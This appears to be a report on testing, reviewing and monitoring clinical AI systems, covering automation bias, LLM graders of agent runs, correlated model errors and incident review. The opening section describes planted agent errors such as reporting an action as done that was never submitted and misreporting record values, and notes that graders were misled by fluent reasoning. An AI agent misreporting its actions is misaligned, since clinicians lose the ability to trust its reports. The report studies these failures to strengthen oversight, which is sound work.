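A grader that objects to everything catches every error but has a $\Delta$ of zero. When graders saw only the final answer, they objected to 56% of the correct runs, and $\Delta$ was close to zero. When they saw the whole run, including what the hospital record had returned, $\Delta$ rose to 0.75.

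The next table shows how often graders who had the whole run caught each type of error. The rule-based checker is ordinary software that compares orders and reported values with the record.

| Planted error | Average grader | Majority of the six | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Wrong patient | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 95% | 100% | 0% |
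| Required laboratory check skipped | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Action reported as done but never submitted | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Value misreported | 49% | 35% | 70% |

The graders were good at spotting a wrong detail in an order. They were worse at noticing that an agent had ignored a result or misreported a value, errors that can make a sick patient look well. Majority voting made detection of misreported values worse, because most graders missed most of them. In nine of 40 sampled "safe" verdicts, the grader acknowledged the contradiction with the record but passed the run anyway. Showing graders the agent's reasoning lowered $\Delta$ for misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because a fluent explanation made the wrong number more believable.

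MedGemma missed four of nine tenfold overdoses even though it was adapted for medicine, while the other five graders caught all nine. Combining rules with a majority vote of the graders caught 97% of the planted errors, more than either method alone. Ghafouri also cites work by Fox and colleagues in which graders of AI-written notes did little better than chance at noticing omissions. That is a serious weakness in a test for unusual presentations, where the typical error is failing to mention a dangerous diagnosis.

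False alarms also limit the graders. If 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the best grader's warnings would be correct, rising to 63% if 5% of runs contained one. The study used short tasks in one simulated record, and it did not test the leading commercial models as graders, which may do better.

A hospital can check its own grader the same way, by planting errors of each type that matters, including omitted diagnoses, in answers that clinicians have approved and counting how many the grader catches. The 3/n rule applies here too, so a grader that catches all 60 planted errors of one type probably misses fewer than 5% of errors like them. Clinicians still need to read a sample of the answers the grader passed in each unusual group, because planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones.

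## Arranging human review that catches both kinds of error

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to catch the system's errors that remain after testing. Whether the clinician can catch them depends on what the screen shows and which outputs someone opens.

### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer who sees only the 02:00 score and old creatinine of the woman recovering from bowel surgery has no reason to object. Adding reviewers helps only if the screen shows that a result was pending or if they open the full record.

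Reviewers can catch most timing failures if they check after the pending result is in. A doctor who opened the patient's record at 02:30 would have found no new creatinine, but by 07:00 it had been there for more than four hours. Software can select cases for review by rerunning every score it computed while a test was pending and sending a clinician only those in which the patient's risk group changed.

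That rerun would not help the man with diabetes and a raised troponin, whose record was already complete. Staff open urgent cases first, so they may not check an answer early if it puts the patient in the routine queue.

Even when someone opens such a case, they may miss the error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from omission errors, in which the clinician does nothing because the software gave no prompt. A false "normal" can cause both. Most experiments make participants look at every case and so measure only commission errors. They probably understate the danger on a ward, where nobody may open the "normal" cases.

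### Pathologists who did better without the software

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, tested whether specialists keep their own judgement when software is wrong. Eight French pathologists read 115 slides of throat biopsies once with the software and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order. They sorted each slide into normal tissue, low-grade dysplasia (mildly abnormal cells), high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. Two other experts had settled the correct answers beforehand.

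The eight readers made 920 assisted reviews, of which 312 were of slides with carcinoma, and they missed the carcinoma in 35 of those. The software was wrong on six of the 39 carcinoma slides, so the assisted reviews divide as follows.

| Software's answer on the carcinoma slide | Assisted reviews | Carcinomas missed by readers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (6 slides) | 48 | 19 (40%) |
| Right (33 slides) | 264 | 16 (6%) |
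| All | 312 | 35 (11%) |

(The paper lists 15 misses in the middle row, which is inconsistent with its total of 35.) The six slides were also difficult, so the software did not cause all 19 shared misses. But in five of those reviews, on four slides, the same pathologist had found the carcinoma without the software. One of the four slides had an invasive cancer growing under a normal surface, which the researchers call an unusual presentation.

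The screen gave a warning on all six. Beside each answer it showed a confidence score, calculated from the two most probable labels:

$$c = p_1 - p_2.$$

If the software gives low-grade dysplasia a probability of 0.45 and high-grade dysplasia 0.40, then $c$ is only 0.05, which means the two are nearly tied. The six wrong answers all had low scores, but a newly qualified pathologist and one who did not specialise in this area still accepted answers of "normal" or "low-grade". Two specialists also missed carcinomas, but they called them high-grade dysplasia, a less harmful mistake. Every reader had already received a written guide and a tutorial, so Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low confidence. An alert would still miss some errors, because two of the three high-grade dysplasias that the software wrongly called carcinoma had high confidence scores, though the readers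 corrected all three.

Overall, the software raised readers' sensitivity for carcinoma from 82.7% to 88.8%, reducing misses from about 54 to 35. Since readers lost at least five correct answers, they must have gained at least 24. Some of the changes in both directions are probably ordinary variation, because a pathologist who reads the same difficult slide twice won't always give the same answer. The readers also had good reason to stay alert, because a third of the slides contained carcinoma. A reviewer who sees one cancer in 500 images may be easier to mislead.

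### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias more directly by planting errors in the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

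| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. The review cautions against applying these figures to practice, partly because the AI product did not exist.

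Teaching doctors about AI does not remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to judge a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

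In a simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved unaided, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that showing the software's reasons does not reliably help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors, aims to match doctors' scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice, because doctors who distrusted all advice would also reject correct answers.

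One trial in real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors whose patients had used a chatbot before the visit with notes by doctors whose patients had not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But because the comparison was between whole sets of notes, a doctor accepting wrong advice in a few cases would barely affect the result.

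### Errors that survive editing

A trial in a children's emergency department shows which written errors doctors remove. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) gives the main results from the preprint. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents either assembled from the usual templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 of them, including 58 with AI drafts. Doctors checked every draft and edited 48 of the 58.

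| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Corrected by doctors | Left in the final document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement without support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

A doctor who has just seen a child will probably notice an invented symptom, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation is more plausible. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and both look normal in a medical document. Assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as having serious consequences, and families understood both kinds of document equally well. The trial took place at one hospital and did not follow the children's health after discharge.

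Doctors changed 83% of the drafts but left 20 of the 44 errors in place, so the number of edits would have been a poor measure of safety here. A hospital can measure what its reviewers miss by keeping each unedited draft and having someone compare a sample of drafts and final versions with the record.

### The "Annie" record

A reviewer can also spot an error and still let it through. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a healthy London man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he didn't have diabetes. His general practice used Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that suggests codes and summaries for incoming documents. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis at about that time, but the summary described chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, and listed drugs with their doses. It gave the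 sender as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". The error was discovered when a nurse taking a routine blood sample asked him about the diagnosis.

Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the NHS, called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He said a medical summariser had noticed the mistake and begun to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. He also said a person must review every document before the practice files it. Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions. Another NHS employee disagreed with the emphasis on human error and told Nolan that such slips were "fairly inevitable" if the software produced completely inaccurate summaries.

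According to Noble, the summariser read the document properly, so more training in spotting errors would not have helped. The practice needed software that blocked an AI draft from being filed until someone had confirmed the final text. The software could also have checked the sender against a list of real hospitals, which would have stopped this document before a person saw it.

### Comparing the arrangements

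The next table compares six ways of arranging review for a system that has called 10,000 patients normal and missed disease in 20 of them. It assumes that a reader who doesn't know the system's answer recognises 80% of the misses, and that one who has already seen "normal" recognises 60%. The 60% is about how often the pathologists overruled the software on the six carcinoma slides it got wrong. The table also assumes that 12 of the 20 misses are among the 1,000 patients in groups known to be risky. The 80% and the size of the risky groups are invented.

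| Arrangement | "Normal" cases read | Misses caught on average | Readings for each miss caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 0 | 0 | – |
| Every case, after seeing the system's answer | 10,000 | 12 | 833 |
| Every case, before seeing it | 10,000 | 16 | 625 |
| Two readers for every case, both before seeing it | 20,000 | 19 | 1,042 |
| Random 5%, answer hidden | 500 | 0.8 | 625 |
| 500 cases from the risky groups, answer hidden | 500 | 4.8 | 104 |

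Reviewing alarms removes false ones but can't recover a miss. It can even lower sensitivity, because the reviewer will sometimes dismiss a true alarm. If a system flags 90% of sick patients and the reviewer accepts 95% of those flags, together they find

$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 85.5\%.$$

Reading a case first protects a clinician's judgement only if the software hides its answer until the clinician has recorded a verdict. Someone else should then settle any disagreement, or the reader may switch to the software's answer. In the pathology experiment, this procedure would have preserved the five carcinoma diagnoses that readers made only without the software. The procedure takes longer, and it suits images better than summaries because a doctor who has to read the whole record first gains little from a summary.

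A second reviewer adds most when the two reviewers tend to make different mistakes. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, two reviewers judged 292 AI-written discharge letters. Both distrusted nine letters, and they disagreed about whether to trust another 34. On average, a reviewer working alone would have passed 17 letters that the other distrusted, although distrust doesn't prove that a letter was wrong.

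Two readers are less independent when they use the same software. In the pathology experiment, agreement between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they had the software (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Part of that rise came from both being right more often, but the software could also lead both to make the same mistake. At least one of the two should therefore read without it.

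### Sampling the "normal" outputs

Few hospitals can afford to have someone read every "normal" case again, so they need to choose a sample. If they review a random share $f$ of the outputs and these contain $m$ misses, the chance that at least one miss is in the sample is

$$1 - (1-f)^m = 1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

for a 5% sample of the 10,000 outputs with 20 misses. A 1% sample has an 18% chance, and a chance of 95% takes a sample of about 14%, or 1,400 cases. The reviewer also has to recognise the miss. If reviewers recognise 80%, the chance for the 5% sample falls to 56%.

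The 5% sample contains one of the 20 misses on average, so it protects very few patients. Its purpose is to estimate how many misses there are. Dividing the number found by the share reviewed and by the reviewers' recognition rate gives

$$\frac{1}{0.05 \times 0.8} = 25$$

misses if the reviewers find one. With so little data, the true number could be anywhere from one to about 140. If they find none, there could still be as many as 75. The estimate becomes useful only after several rounds of sampling.

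Hospitals can measure reviewers' recognition rate by mixing confirmed cases of disease into the sample without telling the reviewers which they are. This also stops reviewers from assuming that every case is normal. Without confirmed cases, a review that finds no missed disease could mean either that the system missed nobody or that the reviewers failed to recognise the cases it missed.

Targeted review finds more misses than random review for the same work. To find timing failures, reviewers select outputs that the system produced while a relevant test was pending. To find interpretive failures, they select scores just below the alert threshold and patients from the groups on the testers' list of unusual presentations. In the table, 500 targeted readings catch six times as many misses as 500 random ones. But some readings should stay random, because targeted ones can't reveal a group that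 nobody thought to list, as initially happened with abnormal bones in the hip-fracture audit.

Software can also show a reviewer where to look within a document. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports that GPT-4, now an old model, left relevant information out of 47% of its summaries, mostly from the examination findings and the history of the complaint. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that marks possible omissions in AI summaries. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, some with the marks and some without. They found 50.4% of the true omissions without the marks and 79.0% with them, but the second figure counts every omission the tool marked, whether or not the clinician agreed that it was important. The clinicians' own detection rose by only 9.9 points, which could be due to chance, and they highlighted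 only about half of the sentences that the tool had marked.

### A second model as the reviewer

Having another AI model check the "normal" outputs is far cheaper than paying clinicians to do it, but real models tend to miss the same patients. If two models each missed 10% of sick patients and their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same patient only 1% of the time. When their errors overlap, that rate is higher.

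Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) summarises a study by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues. They examined the predictions of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech on 1.7 million items from 2020 to 2022. In every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same item more often than expected from their separate error rates. When one system improved, it mainly helped people whom the other systems already classified correctly.

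The researchers also compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The models' results coincided more than expected on darker skin and slightly less than expected on lighter skin, while the dermatologists showed no such difference. For patients with darker skin, a person would therefore have been a more independent check on a model than another model. The researchers suspected that shared training data and shared underlying models were the cause, but the companies had not published enough for them to test this. Those models are now old, but the newer ones in *ClinEdge* also tended to fail on the same cases, though only modestly more often than chance would predict.

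A second model that normally finds 90% of sick patients would catch 18 of the original system's 20 misses if the two models' errors were unrelated, but only eight if it failed on 12 of the same patients. With a specificity of 90%, it would also flag about 1,000 healthy people. Clinicians would still find misses more often among the flagged cases than in a random sample, so the second model is useful for choosing which cases they read. But a negative result from it shouldn't settle a case, because both models would have missed the other 12 patients. Before buying a second model, a hospital can test it on the original system's confirmed misses and count how many it catches.

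### The case for less review

Review takes time that clinicians could spend on patients. At two minutes each, reading all 10,000 "normal" cases takes 333 hours, or about 21 hours for each of the 16 missed cases found. That may be worthwhile for a cancer that surgeons can still remove, but it is hardly worthwhile for a condition that will become obvious within a week without causing harm.

Clinicians also overestimate the time that AI drafts save them. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital doctors received AI summaries every night. Nearly a third thought they saved more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured average saving was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. Average exhaustion scores improved, yet three of the ten doctors who answered the survey reported a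 higher mental load. Adding a second check to each draft could easily use up those three minutes.

Editing can also make a draft worse. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency doctors produced discharge notes with and without a language model. The model's drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness before the doctors edited them and 4.23 afterwards, a small but statistically significant drop. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports that doctors approved 92% of AI-generated summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of clinician-written ones. Approval is weaker evidence than a comparison with the record, since doctors in the children's emergency department signed documents that still contained errors.

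In diagnosis, some models now outperform doctors on the same information. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The study compared the model with doctors working alone, so it doesn't show whether a doctor's review would have raised or lowered the 67%. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested doctors with access to GPT-4 in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, this access did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, even though the model did well alone. A doctor using a strong model can therefore be less accurate than the model alone.

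In the pathology experiment, by contrast, human review reduced the number of misses. If the hospital had accepted all the software's answers, the 312 carcinoma reviews would have contained 48 misses. The readers corrected 29 of those but overruled 16 right answers, which left 35. In those 16 reviews, they called the cancer high-grade dysplasia even though the software had usually been highly confident. Review would have helped more if the readers had overruled the software only when its confidence was low.

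A hospital can make the same count for its own system by comparing how many errors reviewers fix with how many they introduce, separately for typical and unusual cases. If reviewers introduce as many errors as they fix in a group, and the new errors are at least as serious, routine review of that group adds work without benefit. The hospital can then stop it, but should keep the random sample with hidden answers, because otherwise no clinician would see the system's misses in that group.

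## Monitoring, reporting and investigating failures in use

Some errors will get past both testing and review, so a hospital has to look for them while the system is in use. Timing failures leave traces in the data feed within hours. Hospitals usually discover an interpretive failure only when a patient the system classified as normal turns out to be ill, which can take months.

### Signals of a timing failure

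The most direct signal of late data is feed delay, the time each input takes to arrive, measured continuously. The average delay can mislead because it leaves out values that haven't arrived. If the laboratory interface fails at 01:00, a screen showing the average delay may still read ten minutes at 03:00. The hospital should therefore also track how long ago the newest value arrived.

The gap between results that should trigger an alarm depends on the time of day. Suppose a laboratory releases results at random, averaging 30 an hour by day and three an hour at night. The chance that a given hour brings no result is $e^{-30}$ by day, which is practically zero, but $e^{-3}$, or 5%, at night. An alarm set to one hour would therefore go off on many nights when nothing was wrong. With a three-hour limit, the chance at night falls to $e^{-9}$, about one in 8,000.

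To find results that never reach the database, the hospital can compare how many creatinine results the laboratory released yesterday with how many the database received.

Another signal is the share of patients with a missing input. Suppose the 02:00 kidney run scores 400 patients, and on an ordinary night 24 of them (6%) have no creatinine from the past 24 hours. If the gaps are independent, the standard deviation of that number is

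$$\sqrt{400 \times 0.06 \times 0.94} \approx 4.7,$$

so an alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 39 patients. A broken interface would soon push the count past that. But the woman recovering from bowel surgery would not have been in the count, because her normal creatinine from Monday morning was only 20 hours old. To include patients like her, the hospital also needs to count those with a test in progress when the run starts.

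Applying the rerun test to every score a day later would have found her. The next table gives invented results for four nights.

| Night | Patients scored | No creatinine in the past 24 hours | Moved to a higher risk group on the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 400 | 23 | 5 |
| Tuesday | 396 | 26 | 6 |
| Wednesday | 404 | 25 | 21 |
| Thursday | 398 | 71 | 24 |

On Wednesday the feed slowed by several hours. Most patients still had a value from the previous day, so the count of missing inputs looked normal even though the system was scoring many patients on old results. On Thursday the feed stopped and both numbers rose. Even on the ordinary nights, five or six patients moved up because the system runs at 02:00, and the hospital has to decide whether it can accept that.

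Rerunning a case a day later checks the system but may come too late to help the patient. The faster rerun described earlier protects patients better because it happens as soon as the pending result arrives.

### Later diagnoses among patients called normal

The best routine signal of an interpretive failure is the number of patients whom the system classified as normal but who later received the diagnosis, counted separately for each group on the testers' list of unusual presentations. Monitoring the data feed does not reveal these failures because they do not disturb it.

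This signal is slow because the patient has to get worse, come back and have the right test. It is incomplete because some patients never do, and others go to another hospital. Suppose software labels 10,000 chest X-rays normal in January and misses disease in 40 of them. The hospital diagnoses four of the 40 within a month, ten within three months and 20 in total. Other hospitals diagnose another eight, and 12 are never diagnosed.

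A hospital can correct for the slowness if it knows from earlier years how quickly such diagnoses arrive. Here half of the diagnoses it will ever make arrive within three months, so the count at three months gives an estimate of

$$\frac{10}{0.5} = 20.$$

This forecast correctly predicts the number the hospital will see, but that is only half of the true total. Cancer registries, death records and insurance claims can help identify some of the rest.

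The delay can also create a false trend. By October, patients scored in January have had nine months to receive a diagnosis, while those scored in September have had one. A chart of missed cases by month will then show a steady decline even if the software has not improved. A fair comparison between months requires the same length of follow-up for each month's patients.

Unequal access to care distorts comparisons between groups in a similar way. If the software misses 20 people in each of two groups, and the hospital later diagnoses 80% of those in the first group and 40% of those in the second, it will count 16 misses in the first and eight in the second. The software will then look safer for the group with poorer follow-up. Trust in the software can also lower the count, because a doctor reassured by a "normal" reading may not order the test that would reveal the error. The random sample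 of normal outputs described earlier avoids both problems, because reviewers check those cases whether or not the patient returns.

A later diagnosis does not prove that the system made an error, because the disease may have begun after the scan. Before counting a miss, a reviewer has to look at the original evidence, preferably mixed with evidence from healthy patients.

### Checks between groups when demographic data are late

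Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each, and that information can arrive late. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied 5.3 million adults at US primary care practices, all of whom eventually had a race or ethnicity on record. The entry came late for 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for more than half. The dates show when the entry reached a national registry, so part of the delay came from transferring the data, as with a late laboratory result.

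The researchers then ran a check on the first quarter of 2018 twice, first with only the entries available immediately after the quarter, when 59% of the patients in the check had one, and then with all the entries. They kept the health data fixed, so any change came from the late entries. The patients with late entries were older, made more visits and were less healthy, so the early check made most groups look healthier than they were. It understated by 5.6 percentage points the share of Hispanic patients who had a standard diabetes blood test. In Arkansas it showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than five points.

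Errors were larger for single practices, where 13% of estimates were wrong by more than ten points. Estimating race from names and addresses did not reliably reduce errors.

Gosciak and colleagues measured illness and testing, not AI errors, but a check on missed diagnoses would have the same weakness. The next table gives invented figures for one group of patients classified as normal.

| Entry on group membership | Called normal | Later found ill | Share |
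|---|---|---|---|
| On record at the first check | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% |
| Added later | 4,000 | 60 | 1.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |

If the share in the rest of the hospital is 0.6%, the system appears to do slightly better for this group at the first check, but the complete data show that it does worse. A hospital should therefore report how many patients have no entry yet, and repeat the check after six and twelve months before concluding that the system does equally well for two groups.

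### What incident reports show

A single hospital sees few failures, so national reports are a natural place to look for patterns. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes the reports it receives about them. Between 2015 and October 2021, these included 266 reports on 25 devices that used machine learning. Problems with data input contributed to 82% of the reported events.

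That percentage is weak evidence about timing failures. Of the 218 input problems, 203 were failures to capture any data, such as a scan that stopped halfway or a machine part that moved unexpectedly. The other 15 involved data that arrived with errors. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, and the share of input problems for the other devices combined could be as low as 41%. The published breakdown has no category for data that arrived late, and none of the devices was a risk score like the sepsis models.

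Problems of use made up 7% of the events but more often involved harm.

| Main problem | Events | Events with harm to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| The device | 248 | 33 (13%) |
| How people used it | 18 | 10 (56%) |

The harm rate was about four times as high for problems of use as for malfunctions. Part of the difference may come from reporting, because makers have to report many malfunctions that hurt nobody, while harmless user errors probably go unreported.

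Events labeled "use" errors can also involve what looks like an interpretive failure. Five of the 18 events involved people whose home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack. The maker called these use errors because the product is meant to detect irregular rhythms, not heart attacks. At least one of the five delayed seeking help because of the result.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls. They counted a recall once for each device it covered, so one fault could count several times. Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost function. A timing failure could fall under either heading. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance for sale,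 and devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls each. The count excludes software updates that makers did not label as recalls, and a maker would probably use such an update to repair a faulty data feed.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used an earlier cut-off date and found 43 recalled devices among 903 in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They also searched FDA reports and the safety notices that makers publish in 18 European countries. Problems of use appeared for 12 of the recalled devices, software faults for 11 and wrong or unexpected output for ten. But 22 of the 43 had no matching report or notice. Matching by name may have missed some, yet a hospital that waits for public reports would apparently have no warning by the time of many recalls.

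A Reuters review, reprinted as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), covers later reports than either recall study. It found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of devices that use AI. At least 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. One surgical navigation system, TruDi, had eight reports of malfunction or injury in about three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards.

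Those numbers don't show that AI made TruDi more dangerous, because nobody has published how many operations used it in each period. A hundred reports from 100,000 operations would be a much lower rate than 100 reports from 1,000. The company that now owns TruDi says the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong. According to the FDA, such reports often lack detail, can describe the same incident more than once, and cannot by themselves establish who or what was to blame.

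According to 16 reports, Medtronic heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that its own review found only one missed event, and that some of the other reports involved problems with the data display. It did not fully explain each case, so outsiders can't check that conclusion. An investigator would need the record as the device received it to tell a timing failure from an interpretive one, and public reports seldom contain that record.

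Many failures go unreported. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, a US hospital group, describes simulations in which 75% of doctors missed an error in a message that AI had drafted for them. MedStar lets staff mark a safety report as involving AI, but Ratwani calls this a weak solution because staff may blame something else. That seems especially likely for timing failures, which ward staff might well report as laboratory delays. Duke Health is adding a similar mark to its reports and bringing in clinicians who know the software to review them.

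### A timing failure under review

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality meetings, where they reconstruct a case that went badly and agree on changes without blaming individuals. Mui and colleagues adapt this practice to AI. After someone notices an event, staff record the clinical facts, preserve the technical evidence, hold a review with people from several fields and track the agreed changes until they are complete.

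We can extend the invented case of the woman recovering from bowel surgery. The 07:00 list put her in the lowest risk group, so the day team planned to see her last. At 07:20 a doctor checking a wound note in her chart saw the new creatinine result. At 09:15 the doctor stopped the painkiller that can harm the kidneys, before the next dose was due at 10:00. She came to no further harm, so this was a near miss.

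The ward can record the clinical facts the same morning. Someone with access to the software needs to save the technical evidence sooner, because systems may overwrite it.

| Evidence to preserve | In this case |
|---|---|
| Input | The as-of record at 02:00, with Monday's creatinine and the status of the new sample |
| Output | Her score, and the list as the day team saw it |
| Version and settings | The model, its thresholds and its rule for missing values |
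| Logs | When the run started, when each value reached the database, who opened the list |
| Intended and actual use | Whether the hospital had approved the list for deciding whom to see first |
| Safe output | "New creatinine pending, score provisional" |
| Detection | A doctor found the error by chance, and no alarm went off |

If a log no longer exists, the reviewers continue and record the gap as a weakness for the hospital to fix. Mui and colleagues do not require a technical reconstruction, but it is worth the effort for the errors discussed here, since only the rerun test can show that the new creatinine would have changed the score.

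The reviewers then classify the event in four parts. The trigger is the condition that exposed the weakness, here a blood sample still in the laboratory when the batch run began. The mechanism is how the system turned that condition into a risk, here by using Monday's value without marking it as old. The clinical pathway is the effect on care. The woman went to the bottom of the list and nearly received another dose. The corrective action is to recalculate the score when the laboratory releases a result and to show the age of each value on the list.

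Separating the trigger from the mechanism affects what the hospital repairs. If the reviewers wrote only "late result", they might ask the laboratory to work faster. The laboratory had taken 85 minutes from the blood draw to the release. Even if it worked faster, some sample would always be in progress at 02:00, and the system would still use old values that are not marked as old.

Each corrective action also needs an owner, a deadline and a way to tell whether it worked. The hospital could make the head of clinical informatics responsible, allow six weeks, and expect the number of patients who move up on the next-day rerun to fall from five or six a night to nearly zero.

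There is little evidence for this framework so far. Mui and colleagues tried it on five illustrative cases, produced by giving short written scenarios to language models. In one, the model recommended a daily dose of methotrexate, a drug that patients with arthritis take weekly. None of the five involves a late result. Two of the paper's authors reviewed the cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. Even if those 20 judgements were independent, perfect agreement would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 14%, and outside reviewers working on messy real events would probably agree less often. No hospital trial has yet tested whether such reviews prevent repeat failures.

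### The same review for a missed unusual case

Suppose a nurse noticed the raised troponin of the 74-year-old man with diabetes at 17:00, two hours after the language model had put him in the routine queue, and his treatment for the heart attack started late.

| | Woman after bowel surgery | Man with nausea and a raised troponin |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A sample in progress at the time of the run | A heart attack without chest pain |
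| Mechanism | Old value used without a mark | The commonest explanation preferred over the troponin |
| Clinical pathway | Wrong place on the list, dose stopped in time | Routine queue, two-hour delay in treatment |
| Corrective action | New schedule and display | Fixed rule for raised troponin, test of similar cases |
| Sign of success | Fewer score changes on the rerun | Lower miss rate in that group |

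The man's case also needs different evidence. Feed logs matter less, because they only have to confirm that the model received the troponin result. The exact prompt, the vendor's hidden instructions, and the model's version and settings matter more. The hospital should immediately run the same input several times, because the vendor may update the model before the meeting, and nobody could then reproduce the answer.

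The wording of the output can help investigators identify why the model failed. If the output mentioned the raised troponin but still assigned the patient to the routine queue, the model identified the danger sign but did not act on it. If the output never mentioned the troponin, the model may have missed it. A fixed rule that keeps every patient with a raised troponin out of the routine queue would address both failures, but it would not help with other unusual presentations, such as sepsis without fever.

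Reviewers should also search for other patients with the same problem. They can list everyone from the past six months who had a raised troponin and was placed in the routine queue, then find out what happened to them. If the model is changed and then gets this man's case right, that is almost no evidence that the problem is fixed. The hospital would need about 60 similar cases without a miss to support a miss rate below 5%, so it may have to keep this review open for a year or more, whereas an improvement in the kidney score could be visible within a week.

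### Who must be told

The near miss with the kidney score is a useful test of the reporting rules, because it came from late data and injured nobody.

In the United States, makers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have contributed to. Makers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals may report these malfunctions but do not have to, so the woman's hospital would have no duty to report. The maker could argue that its software did not malfunction, since it ran on time and used the data the hospital supplied.

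The kidney score may not count as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that US law excludes some decision-support software from device regulation, and that the FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion on 6 January 2026. The exclusion covers software that gives health professionals recommendations whose basis they can review themselves. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), excluded software does not have to meet the FDA's requirements after it goes on sale, which implies that nobody has to file device reports about it.

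Law firms and legal commentators stress different parts of the FDA's new guidance on urgent decisions. An article in the National Law Review notes that the FDA no longer lists "time-critical decision making" as a feature that makes software a device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says the FDA intends not to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, but this new policy excludes software that predicts a time-critical event. The two accounts are compatible, but they leave the status of a nightly kidney score uncertain. It would depend largely on how the maker designed the score and described its purpose.

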